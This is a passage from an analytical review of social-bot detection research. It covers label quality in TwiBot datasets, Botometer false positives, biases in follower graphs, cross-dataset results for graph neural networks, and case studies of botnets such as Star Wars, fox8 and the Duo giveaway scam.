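For TwiBot-20, five crowd workers judged each unverified account, and the label was kept if four agreed. Feng and colleagues sent the owners of many disputed accounts a simple question by direct message, examined the remaining cases themselves and discarded those they couldn't settle. In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues later criticised TwiBot-20 because crowd workers' labels are noisy and tend to include people mislabelled as bots. They put the accuracy standard for its labels at 80 per cent.

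Some accounts may have no clear label. Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues, in *Why a bot is undetectable?*, examined 215 TwiBot-20 accounts that a random forest had misclassified. Some were meme accounts, influencers and political commentators that even a person would struggle to classify. Others had only two or three posts, too few for averages such as links per post to mean much.

Buying accounts avoids these judgements, but a purchase only shows who supplied an account, not whether it is automated. One company that sold likes on VKontakte paid real people to provide them. In one of their training sets, Beskow and Carley labelled accounts as bots if their names were 15 random characters. Such a name suggests that software registered the account, not that software runs it. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for these labels.

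TwiBot-22 has a million labels, too many to assign by hand. Experts labelled 1,000 accounts, five experts to an account, and TwiBot-22 used 800 of these accounts to train seven classifiers. It discarded the 40 per cent of each classifier's answers with the lowest confidence and combined the rest with eight rules, such as whether an account was verified or used spam keywords. A program called Snorkel then estimated how reliable each source was and gave every account a probability of being a bot. A neural network trained on those probabilities produced the final labels.

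The final labels were 90.5 per cent accurate on the 200 expert-labelled accounts held back for testing. That is better than 80 per cent, but with a sample of only 200, the figure is uncertain by about four points either way. If the same error rate holds for all million accounts, about 95,000 labels are wrong, which is a lot when only 139,943 accounts are labelled as bots. Labelling every account human would be 86 per cent accurate on the 200 accounts if they had the same mix of bots and humans as the full dataset.

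Circularity is a more serious problem. Three of the seven classifiers that produced the labels are graph neural networks, so a graph-based detector can score higher by repeating their mistakes. The experts' labels would be a better test of the graph features because they don't come from a classifier, but 200 accounts are too few to reliably detect a gain of three or four points.

### Botometer on newly labelled accounts

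Botometer, then called BotOrNot, matched only 48 per cent of the annotators' labels in the study by Gilani and colleagues. Labelling every account human would have matched 56 per cent. The 48 per cent figure is hard to interpret as a fall in accuracy, because it comes from a single comparison rather than repeated tests of the same accounts. The annotators also counted any account that posted through software as automated, including those of news agencies, whereas BotOrNot had been trained on social bots caught by honeypots.

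Feng, Tan and colleagues tested a later version of Botometer on nine datasets for *TwiBot-22*. It was 71.6 per cent accurate on the Gilani accounts, and its accuracy ranged from 49.9 per cent on TwiBot-22 to 94.2 per cent on Cresci-17. A single accuracy figure for Botometer therefore means little without the name of the dataset.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify: members of the German parliament and the US Congress, bots that mostly announced themselves as bots, and accounts labelled by Varol and colleagues. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The overall AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.94 in the original work. It was 0.93 for American politicians and bots but only 0.76 for German ones.

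To imitate Twitter, the researchers resampled the accounts so that 15 per cent were bots. With a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.20. When they used German politicians as the human accounts, precision fell to 0.24, so about three out of four flagged accounts belonged to members of parliament. The researchers checked the 27 politicians above the threshold and found some automation in only one account, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the other accounts had hardly been active.

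The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 per cent of the newly collected bots and 14 per cent of the Varol bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* reports similar false positives: Botometer flagged 60 of 515 members of the German parliament, seven of 68 Nobel laureates, and a third of 396 employees of the German news agency dpa.

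Botometer did not use follow lists, so these results concern profiles, posts and interaction networks. A follow graph doesn't depend on language or recent posting, so it might help with German politicians who rarely post, but none of these tests included one.

### Three biases in follower graphs

Researchers can save an account's profile and posts when they first label it, but they often collect the follow lists later, after some accounts have disappeared. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could still use 699 of the 826 bots and 1,462 of the 1,747 humans in the Varol dataset, so the two groups had shrunk by almost the same proportion. The loss can still distort the graph, because the bots that Twitter suspends are likely to be the easiest to detect.

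Suspensions also change the graphs of the bots that survive. Suppose a bot follows 99 other bots that all follow each other, plus 99 unrelated accounts with no links among themselves or to those bots. Its local clustering coefficient is 4,851 / 19,503, or 0.25. If the platform suspends 80 of the other bots and they disappear from the lists, the coefficient falls to 171 / 6,903, or 0.025. A graph collected afterwards would lack most of the evidence that this bot belonged to a botnet. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the lists on the day they label the accounts.

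The second bias comes from growing a dataset along follow links. If researchers start with a few known bots and look for more among their followers, every bot they add in the first round follows a known bot. The number of known bots an account follows will then seem to predict bots very well, while bots that don't follow each other never enter the dataset. Beskow and Carley built their hand-labelled test set partly this way.

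TwiBot-22 has a different version of the problem, because one of its sampling rules chose neighbours with a probability proportional to how much they differed from the account being expanded. If the rule was using follower counts and the account had 100 followers, a neighbour with 10,100 followers was 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with 110. A classifier that uses the average popularity of an account's neighbours would partly be picking up the effect of this rule.

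Bought followers introduce a third bias, because accounts from one seller follow the same customers. If researchers split 1,000 such accounts at random into training and test data, a classifier can learn the customers' names and recognise nearly all the test accounts, but it would fail on accounts from a seller with different customers. Methods that use the identity of neighbours, such as node2vec and the patterns counted by Ran and colleagues, are the most vulnerable to this bias. Duplication measures overlap without using names, so it is more likely to carry over. But duplication would also be high for real people whose accounts a service had used to follow its customers, so it may detect the service rather than automation.

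Bought accounts follow whichever account the researchers bought them for, and one group of humans in Cresci-15 all followed the project's own account. Unless researchers remove the followed accounts from the graph, a classifier can also infer an account's label from a single link.

Even an account's profile can show which set of bought followers it came from. Hays and colleagues could tell two such sets apart with 97 per cent accuracy by asking a single question about each profile. A fair test therefore leaves all the accounts from one seller out of the training data, as Kolomeets and colleagues did on VKontakte.

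### Graph-based detectors on other datasets

*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. They trained five graph neural networks on Cresci-15 and tested them on TwiBot-20. They also developed MGDIL, which needs no graph. It turns an account's profile into text, has a large language model summarise the posts, and uses a smaller language model to convert the result into a list of numbers. Training penalises numbers that can be used to identify which dataset an account came from.

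The researchers then replaced the usual account features in the same five networks with MGDIL's numbers. The table shows percentage accuracy on TwiBot-20. The first column comes from the evaluation in *TwiBot-22*.

| Network | Trained on TwiBot-20 | Trained on Cresci-15 | Trained on Cresci-15, with MGDIL's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 77.5 | 56.1 | 79.1 |
| GAT | 83.3 | 64.0 | 79.2 |
| BotRGCN | 85.8 | 62.7 | 79.5 |
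| RGT | 86.6 | 69.9 | 79.6 |
| HGT | 86.9 | 63.4 | 79.5 |

With their usual features, the networks lost 17 to 24 points when the training data came from another dataset, and the GCN did no better than labeling every account a bot. The networks' scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of 7 to 17 points across five runs. A plain neural network that used only profiles scored 71.3, but it was trained on many more datasets, so its lead doesn't show that profiles carry over better.

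In the last column, which allows a fairer comparison, MGDIL alone scored 79.8, slightly higher than all five networks that combined its numbers with the graph. The three or four points that graph layers had added within TwiBot-20 did not carry over. This result comes from only one pair of datasets. The graph layers were trained only on Cresci-15, where many of the bots were bought followers, and TwiBot-20 has only about one follow link per account. Qiao and colleagues could not run the graph networks on their newer test set, Fox-2023, because it has no follow links.

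Tests between communities in one dataset are easier, because the labelling method stays the same. For *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues trained detectors on one of ten communities and tested them on the others. BotRGCN had the best average accuracy, 3.7 points above RGT. They conclude that graph-based methods generalise better. But GAT, which also uses the graph, averaged 2.6 points below LOBO, which doesn't, even though GAT beat LOBO on the full benchmark.

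He et al. divided MGTAB into ten communities and found that ordinary graph-based detectors carried over poorly from one to another. Adding BotHP's label-free training raised average accuracy by only 1.7 per cent. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) reports that a detector carried over somewhat better between communities after it was trained on the output of bots designed to evade it.

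It is hard to know in advance which network will provide useful training data. *BotTrans* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 90 transfers between ten networks drawn from TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB. The best source network varied with the target, and one that worked well for one target could work badly for another. The paper's method learns from several networks at once and gives more weight to those that resemble the target in account features and local link patterns. It requires the target's follow graph but not its labels.

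Access to data limits such tests too. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) checked a second dataset, TwiBot-20, using only a public sample of 100 accounts. The sample has no labels, so it can't be used to measure a detector's accuracy.

On this evidence, network features do not carry over more reliably than profile and content features. The graph helped some detectors in new communities but not in the comparison between datasets. None of these tests moved a graph-based detector to another platform or measured whether duplication or other properties of a full two-step graph carry over.

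### Precision when bots are rare

Precision also depends on how common bots are, and Twitter claimed that they made up less than 5 per cent of its monetizable users, as Hays and colleagues note. Consider the best clustering of two-step graphs, which had a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.37. If p is the share of accounts that are bots, then:

precision = 0.85p / (0.85p + 0.37(1 − p))

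Among 10,000 accounts, 500 of them bots, this detector would correctly flag 425 bots and wrongly flag 3,515 people. Its precision would be 425 / 3,940, or about 11 per cent.

| Share of bots | Bots flagged, per 10,000 accounts | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 425 | 3,515 | 0.11 |
| 15% | 1,275 | 3,145 | 0.29 |
| 31% (as in the original test) | 2,635 | 2,553 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 4,250 | 1,850 | 0.70 |

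Profile and content features have the same problem. The random forest that Lopez-Joya and colleagues tested on TwiBot-20 found 590 of 640 bots but also flagged 165 of 543 humans. If 5 per cent of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 14 per cent.

If 5 per cent of accounts are bots, a detector that finds 85 per cent of them can wrongly flag at most 4.5 per cent of humans if half the accounts it flags are to be bots. The spammer detector of Yang, Harkreader and Gu had a false positive rate of only 0.4 per cent in cross-validation. If that rate held on new accounts with the same share of bots, 92 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

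The two-step graph would be more useful as a second check. If a profile classifier first produced a group in which half the accounts were bots, applying the graph to that group would raise precision from 50 to 70 per cent and lose 15 per cent of the bots, assuming the same clustering rates. The calculation also assumes that the graph is no more likely to flag people the profile classifier mistook for bots than other people. If new users with sparse profiles also have unusual graphs, the gain would be smaller.

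## What observed bot networks look like and how they change

Researchers have found several bot networks on social media and recorded their follow links. They usually found the network through some other clue, often a mistake by its operator, and used the follow links only to describe it.

### Bots that follow each other

In *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, Echeverria and Zhou (2017) describe how they found the botnet by mapping posts. They sampled 1 per cent of Twitter's account numbers in early 2015 and plotted 20 million posts that carried a location. Some of the posts filled two sharp-cornered rectangles over North America and Europe, including stretches of sea and desert. The 3,244 accounts responsible posted only random quotations from Star Wars novels. A classifier trained on the wording of their posts then found 356,957 such accounts, all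 created between 20 June and 14 July 2013.

None of these accounts had more than 10 followers or followed more than 31 others. The researchers noticed those limits in the first 3,244 accounts and then used them as a filter, so they would have missed any member with 11 followers. The averages, which are more informative, were about two followers and five followed accounts per bot. Other Star Wars bots made up 91 per cent of the bots' followers but only a third of the accounts they followed.

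Even so, the network was extremely sparse. On average, each bot followed fewer than two of the other 356,956, which gives a density of about 0.000005. If every bot in a network of N follows k others, density is k / (N − 1), so it falls as the botnet grows even if k stays the same. The share of an account's followers that belong to the botnet is a much better signal, but investigators can calculate it only once they know which accounts are members.

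The fox8 botnet had more follow links per bot. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports a Twitter search for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it declined a request. The search returned 9,112 accounts. Most of those in a hand-checked sample probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, but some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers traced 1,140 accounts through those web links. On average, these accounts had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, including about 13 of the other bots. The number of follow links inside the network varied little from bot to bot, whereas real follower counts vary widely, so the researchers think these links were engineered.

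They call the network very dense, and its density of about 0.012 is over 2,000 times that of the Star Wars botnet. But the cluster is obvious only to someone who already has the full list of members, and a two-step graph around a single fox8 bot might not reveal it. The 140 accounts that a bot follows include 13 other fox8 bots. If the bots chose each other at random, those 13 would have only about two follow links among themselves (13 × 12 × 0.012), too few to notice among the 19,460 links possible between the 140 accounts.

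### Bots with few links to each other

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts banned by Renren, a Chinese social network where friendship is mutual. Renren had caught about 560,000 of them with older methods, such as spam keywords and user reports, and the researchers' detector caught most of the rest. The researchers counted an account as fake if its purpose was spam or attacks on privacy, whether or not it was automated. However, the programs on sale for managing such accounts automated registration, friend requests and posting.

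About 80 per cent of the fake accounts were not linked to any other fake account. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members. One group contained 63,541 accounts, but they had 73 times as many links to real users as to each other. These accounts had linked to other fake accounts at random points in their history, whereas an operator who wanted to make new accounts look established would have linked them to each other first.

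The researchers concluded that most links between fakes were accidental. The management programs sent requests to popular users, some of whom were fakes, and fakes accepted almost every request they received. Every group had more links to real users than among its own members, so Sybil detectors, which rely on the opposite pattern, would not have found them.

The fakes' friends, however, were rarely friends with each other. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 fakes with 1,000 real users on Renren, measuring clustering among each account's first 50 friends, who form 1,225 possible pairs. Clustering averaged 0.0386 for real users, or about 47 linked pairs, and 0.0006 for fakes, or less than one. Renren had identified these fakes with its older methods, so the researchers had not selected them for low clustering.

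A simple rule found 98.7 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the real users. It flagged accounts with clustering below 0.01, frequent friend requests, and an acceptance rate below one half. The researchers gave no result for the rule without clustering, so we don't know how much clustering contributed. Flagging accounts on request rate alone, at 40 or more an hour, identified about 70 per cent of the fakes with no false positives. Only the platform can see unanswered requests, so an outside researcher would have to rely much more on clustering.

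Some bots have no follow graph to measure. Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, searched for accounts that had posted at least three times in their first hour and then never again. They found more than 500,000 bots registered in February and March 2012. The bots sent spam links, often by mentioning users, so they didn't need followers. About 99 per cent had no followers and 99 per cent followed nobody, although the researchers had not used follow links to select them. Duplication is undefined for an account with no follow links because there are no second-step lists, and its profile already shows that both counts are zero.

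### A network with hubs, a mesh and likes

In May 2018, Wright and Anise, two researchers at Duo Security, noticed bots that copied the names and pictures of cryptocurrency accounts and replied to the real accounts' posts with links to fake giveaways. *Don't @ Me* describes how they collected about 12,000 of these bots through text searches, then used follow links to find more. Starting from a small new sample, they fetched the accounts each bot followed. If many bots followed the same account, they fetched that account's followers, checked them for the scam, and repeated the process with each new bot. This added about 2,600 bots, and they estimated that the whole network had at least 15,000.

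The network had three tiers:

- Scam bots posted the links.
- Hub accounts were accounts that many scam bots followed. They may have had no connection to the operator, who could have picked them to make the bots look legitimate.
- Amplification bots did nothing except like the scam posts.

The follow links revealed two clusters of scam bots. In one, the bots mostly followed a few highly connected hubs, so the network was sparse. In the other, the bots followed each other in a mesh. The amplification bots connected the two clusters by liking posts from both. A study that used only follow links would have missed those bots and might have treated the clusters as separate networks. The map also leaves out any bots that shared no followed accounts with the rest, because the crawl could not reach them.

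A two-step graph of followed accounts would probably detect the mesh, because a bot's neighbours there follow each other. It would be much less useful for a bot in the hub cluster, because it would include the hubs and the accounts they follow, but not the many other bots that follow the same hubs. To find those bots, the program would have to collect followed accounts at the first step and followers at the second. Wright and Anise did this, but a popular hub can have an extremely long follower list.

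### Botnets inside ordinary communities

Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots*, analysed 720 million posts collected from Greek-speaking users from January 2016 to December 2018. They looked for accounts that repeatedly posted nearly the same text at nearly the same time. Two posts counted as copies if they appeared in the same ten-minute window and the words they shared made up at least 70 per cent of all the different words in the two posts. After removing accounts with few posts or few copies, the researchers had 1,850 suspected bots.

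Copying suggests shared software, but some of these labels may be wrong. Many of the copied posts came from services that repost headlines or schedule tweets, which ordinary organisations use too. Botometer could score 1,414 of the accounts and put only 595 of them above the midpoint of its scale.

Just over half of the suspected bots, 944, belonged to one community in the follow graph that also contained most of the politicians and news organisations on the researchers' reference lists. Another 364 were in a community with celebrities, brands and some news accounts. The suspected bots did not form an isolated cluster. Shevtsov and colleagues conclude that the bots mainly targeted politics and news. However, they don't compare the bots with ordinary users, and most Greek-speaking users might belong to the same communities.

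The botnets changed between 2016 and 2018. One large group in the 2016 data had almost disappeared by 2017, when another appeared that kept growing in 2018. Two smaller groups each consisted of accounts created on a single date. The group that used the names of Greek universities stayed active in 2017, but the one that promoted betting vanished. A classifier trained on the 2016 accounts would have learned partly from networks that no longer operated a year later.

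### Followers for sale

In *What They Do in Shadows*, Aggarwal and Kumaraguru (2014) bought followers to study the market for them. They paid 57 merchants between $3 and $14 per thousand followers, with a median of $8. They also signed up for 60 free services, which supplied about 84 followers an hour in exchange for permission to control the customer's account. Altogether they received about 170,000 followers. The free services also displayed their recent customers, and the researchers collected the names of 171,234 of them in four months, including ten with verified Twitter accounts.

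When a person uses a free service, software may therefore have made some of their follows. Other people trade follows by hand. *DECIFE* (Dutta, Aggarwal and Chakraborty, 2021) studied users of YouLikeHits, a service that awards credits for following its other customers, which users then spend on followers of their own. Dutta and colleagues stress that these users control their own accounts and also follow others out of genuine interest. A detector that treats following unrelated accounts as a sign of automation would probably flag them.

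Purchased followers also appear to come and go. For *Followers or Phantoms?*, Aggarwal and Kumaraguru (2014) bought 12,436 followers from two merchants and checked hourly which ones remained. Most disappeared at least once and later returned. The companion study of the wider market suggests that merchants rotate their accounts among customers so that no account follows suspiciously many people at once.

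The study probably overstates how often this happened. It reports that some followers left more than 1,300 times in 1,400 hourly checks. But a program can record a departure only if the follower is present in one check and missing from the next, so 1,400 checks can show at most 700 departures. The figure may instead count the checks in which a follower was missing. If so, the finding that 85 per cent of one merchant's followers left at least 24 times could mean that each was absent for as little as one day in total.

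### Mass following and unfollowing

In 2020, Heidenreich, Mujib and Williams monitored the follower counts of US presidential candidates and other prominent accounts about once a second. They found sudden spikes that reversed immediately and sudden drops that did not (*Investigating Coordinated ‘Social’ Targeting of High-Profile Twitter Accounts*, 2020). Donald Trump's count had about 608 spikes a day, averaging 7,422 followers each. The researchers also downloaded each account's 10,000 newest followers about every three hours and looked for accounts that seemed to follow it repeatedly. They found about 1.4 million for Joe Biden and 1.7 million for Bernie Sanders.

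Heidenreich and colleagues suspect coordinated bots but leave the mechanism open and mention that Twitter itself might have caused the pattern. It also appeared in accounts outside politics, with NASA and BBC Breaking News each having more than 2.2 million of these repeat followers. Thousands of followers vanishing and returning within a second could easily be a fault in how Twitter counted them.

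The figures for Bill Weld, a minor candidate, also suggest a measurement problem. The study attributes 2.4 million follows to 13,496 repeat followers, or about 175 each in roughly 110 days. It also reports that follower lists were not always in the right order, so an account near the end of the 10,000-name list could drop out and reappear without unfollowing anyone. A similar fault could explain some of the movement among purchased followers, so researchers should check that the lists are stable before using unfollowing as a feature.

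### Why a single threshold fails

| Network | Links among the bots | Other links |
|---|---|---|
| Star Wars | Each follows fewer than 2 others | Each follows about 3 outside accounts |
| fox8 | Each follows about 13 others | Each follows about 127 outside accounts |
| Duo, hub cluster | Few | Many follow the same hubs |
| Duo, mesh cluster | Many | Amplification bots like their posts |
| Renren | None for about 80% of the fakes | About 155 real friends each in the largest group |
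| Bursty | Almost none | 99% follow nobody |

A rule that flags low clustering would work on Renren's fakes but miss the mesh that Duo mapped, and a rule that flags high clustering would do the opposite. Both rules together would still miss a bot whose graph falls within the human range, which may be true of many fox8 bots. A rule based on duplication would have the same problem, because duplication varied widely between the follower services that Shah and colleagues studied.

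A classifier with several features can learn more than one pattern, but only from the kinds of bot in its training data. The same limit applies to classifiers that use profile features. Wright and Anise trained a random forest on profiles of older spam bots, and it recognised 80 per cent of the giveaway bots. When they trained it on an equal number of giveaway bots instead, it recognised only 49 per cent of the older ones.

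These cases also leave out the most careful operators. Researchers found the networks through fake locations, copied posts, repeated links or obvious spam. A botnet that avoided all of these and followed only real people could have escaped every search, and its follow links might look different from those observed.

### The cost of faking each kind of feature

The main argument for network features is that they are harder to fake than profiles or text. An operator can easily change profiles and text without anyone else's cooperation. Over a few months, for example, the giveaway bots began to use unusual Unicode characters, add spaces between words, and make small edits to stolen profile pictures.

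Getting real people to connect takes more effort. On Renren, people accepted 26 per cent of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79 per cent of those from normal users. At that rate, a fake would need to send about 600 requests to gain the 155 real friends typical of the largest group. Renren required users who sent 50 or more requests in a day to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop software. A fake that stayed below that limit would have needed a little over 12 days to send its requests. Incoming requests would shorten the wait, but fakes received few.

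On Twitter, an operator can buy followers, trade for them, or look for people who follow back. Echeverria and Zhou argue that bots can deliberately change every feature known to distinguish them from real users. This may be true in principle, but cost still matters for a large botnet. Buying 100 followers for each Star Wars bot at the 2014 median price would have cost about $286,000. The bots could follow each other for free, but an investigator who found one could use its links to find others, as happened with the giveaway scam.

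Bots can gain outside followers more easily by following people who follow back. This also makes a bot's network harder to distinguish from that of a person who follows others to gain followers. The argument that outside followers are hard for bots to get is therefore strongest for links from people who choose their connections carefully, but a program has difficulty recognising such links without trusted accounts to start from.

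The argument hardly applies to lists of followed accounts, which an operator can copy from a real person. Cornelissen and colleagues built their two-step graphs entirely from such lists.

Account age, a profile feature, is also hard to fake with new accounts. Yet most of the fox8 bots were more than seven years old. The study doesn't establish how the operator got them, but buying or hijacking old accounts would avoid waiting for new ones to age.

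### The effect of machine-written posts

The fox8 case is early evidence that fluent machine-written text weakens some content features. Botometer found almost none of the 1,140 bots when the threshold was set at the midpoint of its scale. Its developers trained it before ChatGPT's release and without follow lists, so the result is not evidence about how useful follow lists are.

Tools designed to recognise machine-written text did little better. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that GPTZero gave scores near zero even to posts in which the bots identified themselves as language models. OpenAI's detector looked more promising at first, with an F1 of 0.84 when the researchers averaged its scores over each account's posts and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 bots from an equal number of human accounts.

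They then applied that threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts and flagged 815 of them, or 41 per cent. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short posts were a particular problem. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60 out of 100. These tests date from 2023, so they don't show how well current detectors work on text from current models.

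The researchers found the botnet through a telltale phrase and repeated links to three websites. The bots also promoted similar hashtags and had a similar mix of original posts, replies and retweets. An operator can easily filter out the phrase, but still needs links to send readers to a particular website. Fluent writing can make each post look human, but it may not hide that many accounts are promoting the same thing.

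Recent studies differ on how much content-based detection has worsened. According to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, traditional methods no longer work. But the detector by Qiao and colleagues, which summarises posts with a language model, did well without follow links. This suggests that researchers can improve content features too, although the detector was tested on accounts from 2020.

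The age of the data makes it hard to tell whether network features have become more useful. The follow graphs in TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The fox8 study collected follower and followed lists for its bots but took its human accounts from older datasets. A fair comparison would need bots and people from the same period, with follow lists collected at the same time.

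Better language models could also make follower-graph features less useful for detecting bots. The fox8 operator apparently used ChatGPT to write replies to other accounts, including people outside the botnet. If bots become good enough at conversation to attract real followers, operators will have less need to buy followers or link their bots to each other.
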